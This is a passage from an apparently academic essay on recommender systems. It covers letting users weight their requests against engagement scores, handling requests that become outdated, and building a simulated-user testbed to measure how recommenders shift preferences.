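score = engagement score + w × (how well the item fits the request)

where w is a weight. Suppose a user asks for more news. The engagement score is 7 for a clip and 3 for a news item, and the fit is 0 for the clip and 1 for the news item. The clip ranks first if w is below 4, and the news item ranks first if w is above 4. Someone has to choose w. Platforms usually choose such weights by testing which values work best, and if "best" means more engagement, the proxy would decide how much attention to pay to requests that were meant to correct it. The researchers suggest that users could set the weight themselves. In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd,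 the method increased people's satisfaction and sense of control without reducing engagement, but the group was small.

A request can also become out of date. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, asks what should happen when an instruction conflicts with what the user does afterwards. In his example, someone reads about an illness for two weeks because a friend is being tested for it, and the feed keeps returning to the subject after the friend turns out to be fine. Trattner wants a topic's removal to last for its stated duration unless the user changes it, which would prevent one click from undoing a deliberate decision. He proposes testing whether excluded topics come back early.

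Suppose the user in the invented example asked for more news and fewer clips in January, and by June she watches almost nothing but clips. The platform uses her initial preferences if it follows her request, and something closer to her final ones if it follows her clicks. It can't tell from her viewing whether she has changed her mind or still wants what she asked for but has trouble sticking to it.

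The platform could show her the January request and ask whether it still applies. If she renews it but keeps watching clips, the problem looks like the ordinary gap between engagement and preference. If she withdraws it, her stated preferences have changed, possibly because of the feed. To test whether the feed contributed, the platform could follow the January requests closely for a random half of the users who made them and give the requests little weight for the other half. If far more people in the second group withdrew their requests by June, the feed would have helped change their minds.

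Dated requests would also give researchers an easily collected record of what people wanted before later recommendations influenced them. But the record would cover only people who use the controls.

### A testbed with moving preferences

Researchers could also build a testbed of simulated users whose preferences are known at every moment and can change in response to recommendations. They would run each user twice with the same chance events, once with the recommender and once with a chosen baseline. The difference in preferences between the two runs is exactly how much the recommender shifted them relative to that baseline, which no study of real people can observe in an individual.

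They would then give an estimation method only the data a platform would have, such as clicks and a few survey answers, and compare its estimates with the truth. Carroll and colleagues tested their 2022 method in roughly this way, but with one rule for how users change. A harder test would include some users who grow fond of whatever they are shown, some who get bored of it, and others who only learn what the items are like. It should also include users whose tastes never change while the recommender gets better at predicting them. The correct estimate for these users is zero, and a method that reports a shift is wrongly attributing the recommender's improvement to a change in the users.

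The testbed should check the estimated gaps as well as the estimated preferences, because small errors in the preferences can cause large errors in the gaps. Suppose a user would have valued news at 5 and clips at 3 without the feed, but a method estimates 4.5 and 3.5. Each estimate is off by only half a point, but the method puts the gap for ten clips at 10 instead of 20. If it estimates 4 for both, it puts the gap at zero.

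Passing such a test would be fair evidence that a method can recover preferences from the data a platform has, at least if real users change in one of the ways the researchers simulated. But we would still have to decide which preferences to use. For the user who came to love clips, a perfect testbed would give gaps of 40, 0 and 20, all correct. Its designers could choose one of these as the true gap, but the test would then have the weaknesses of the standard they chose.
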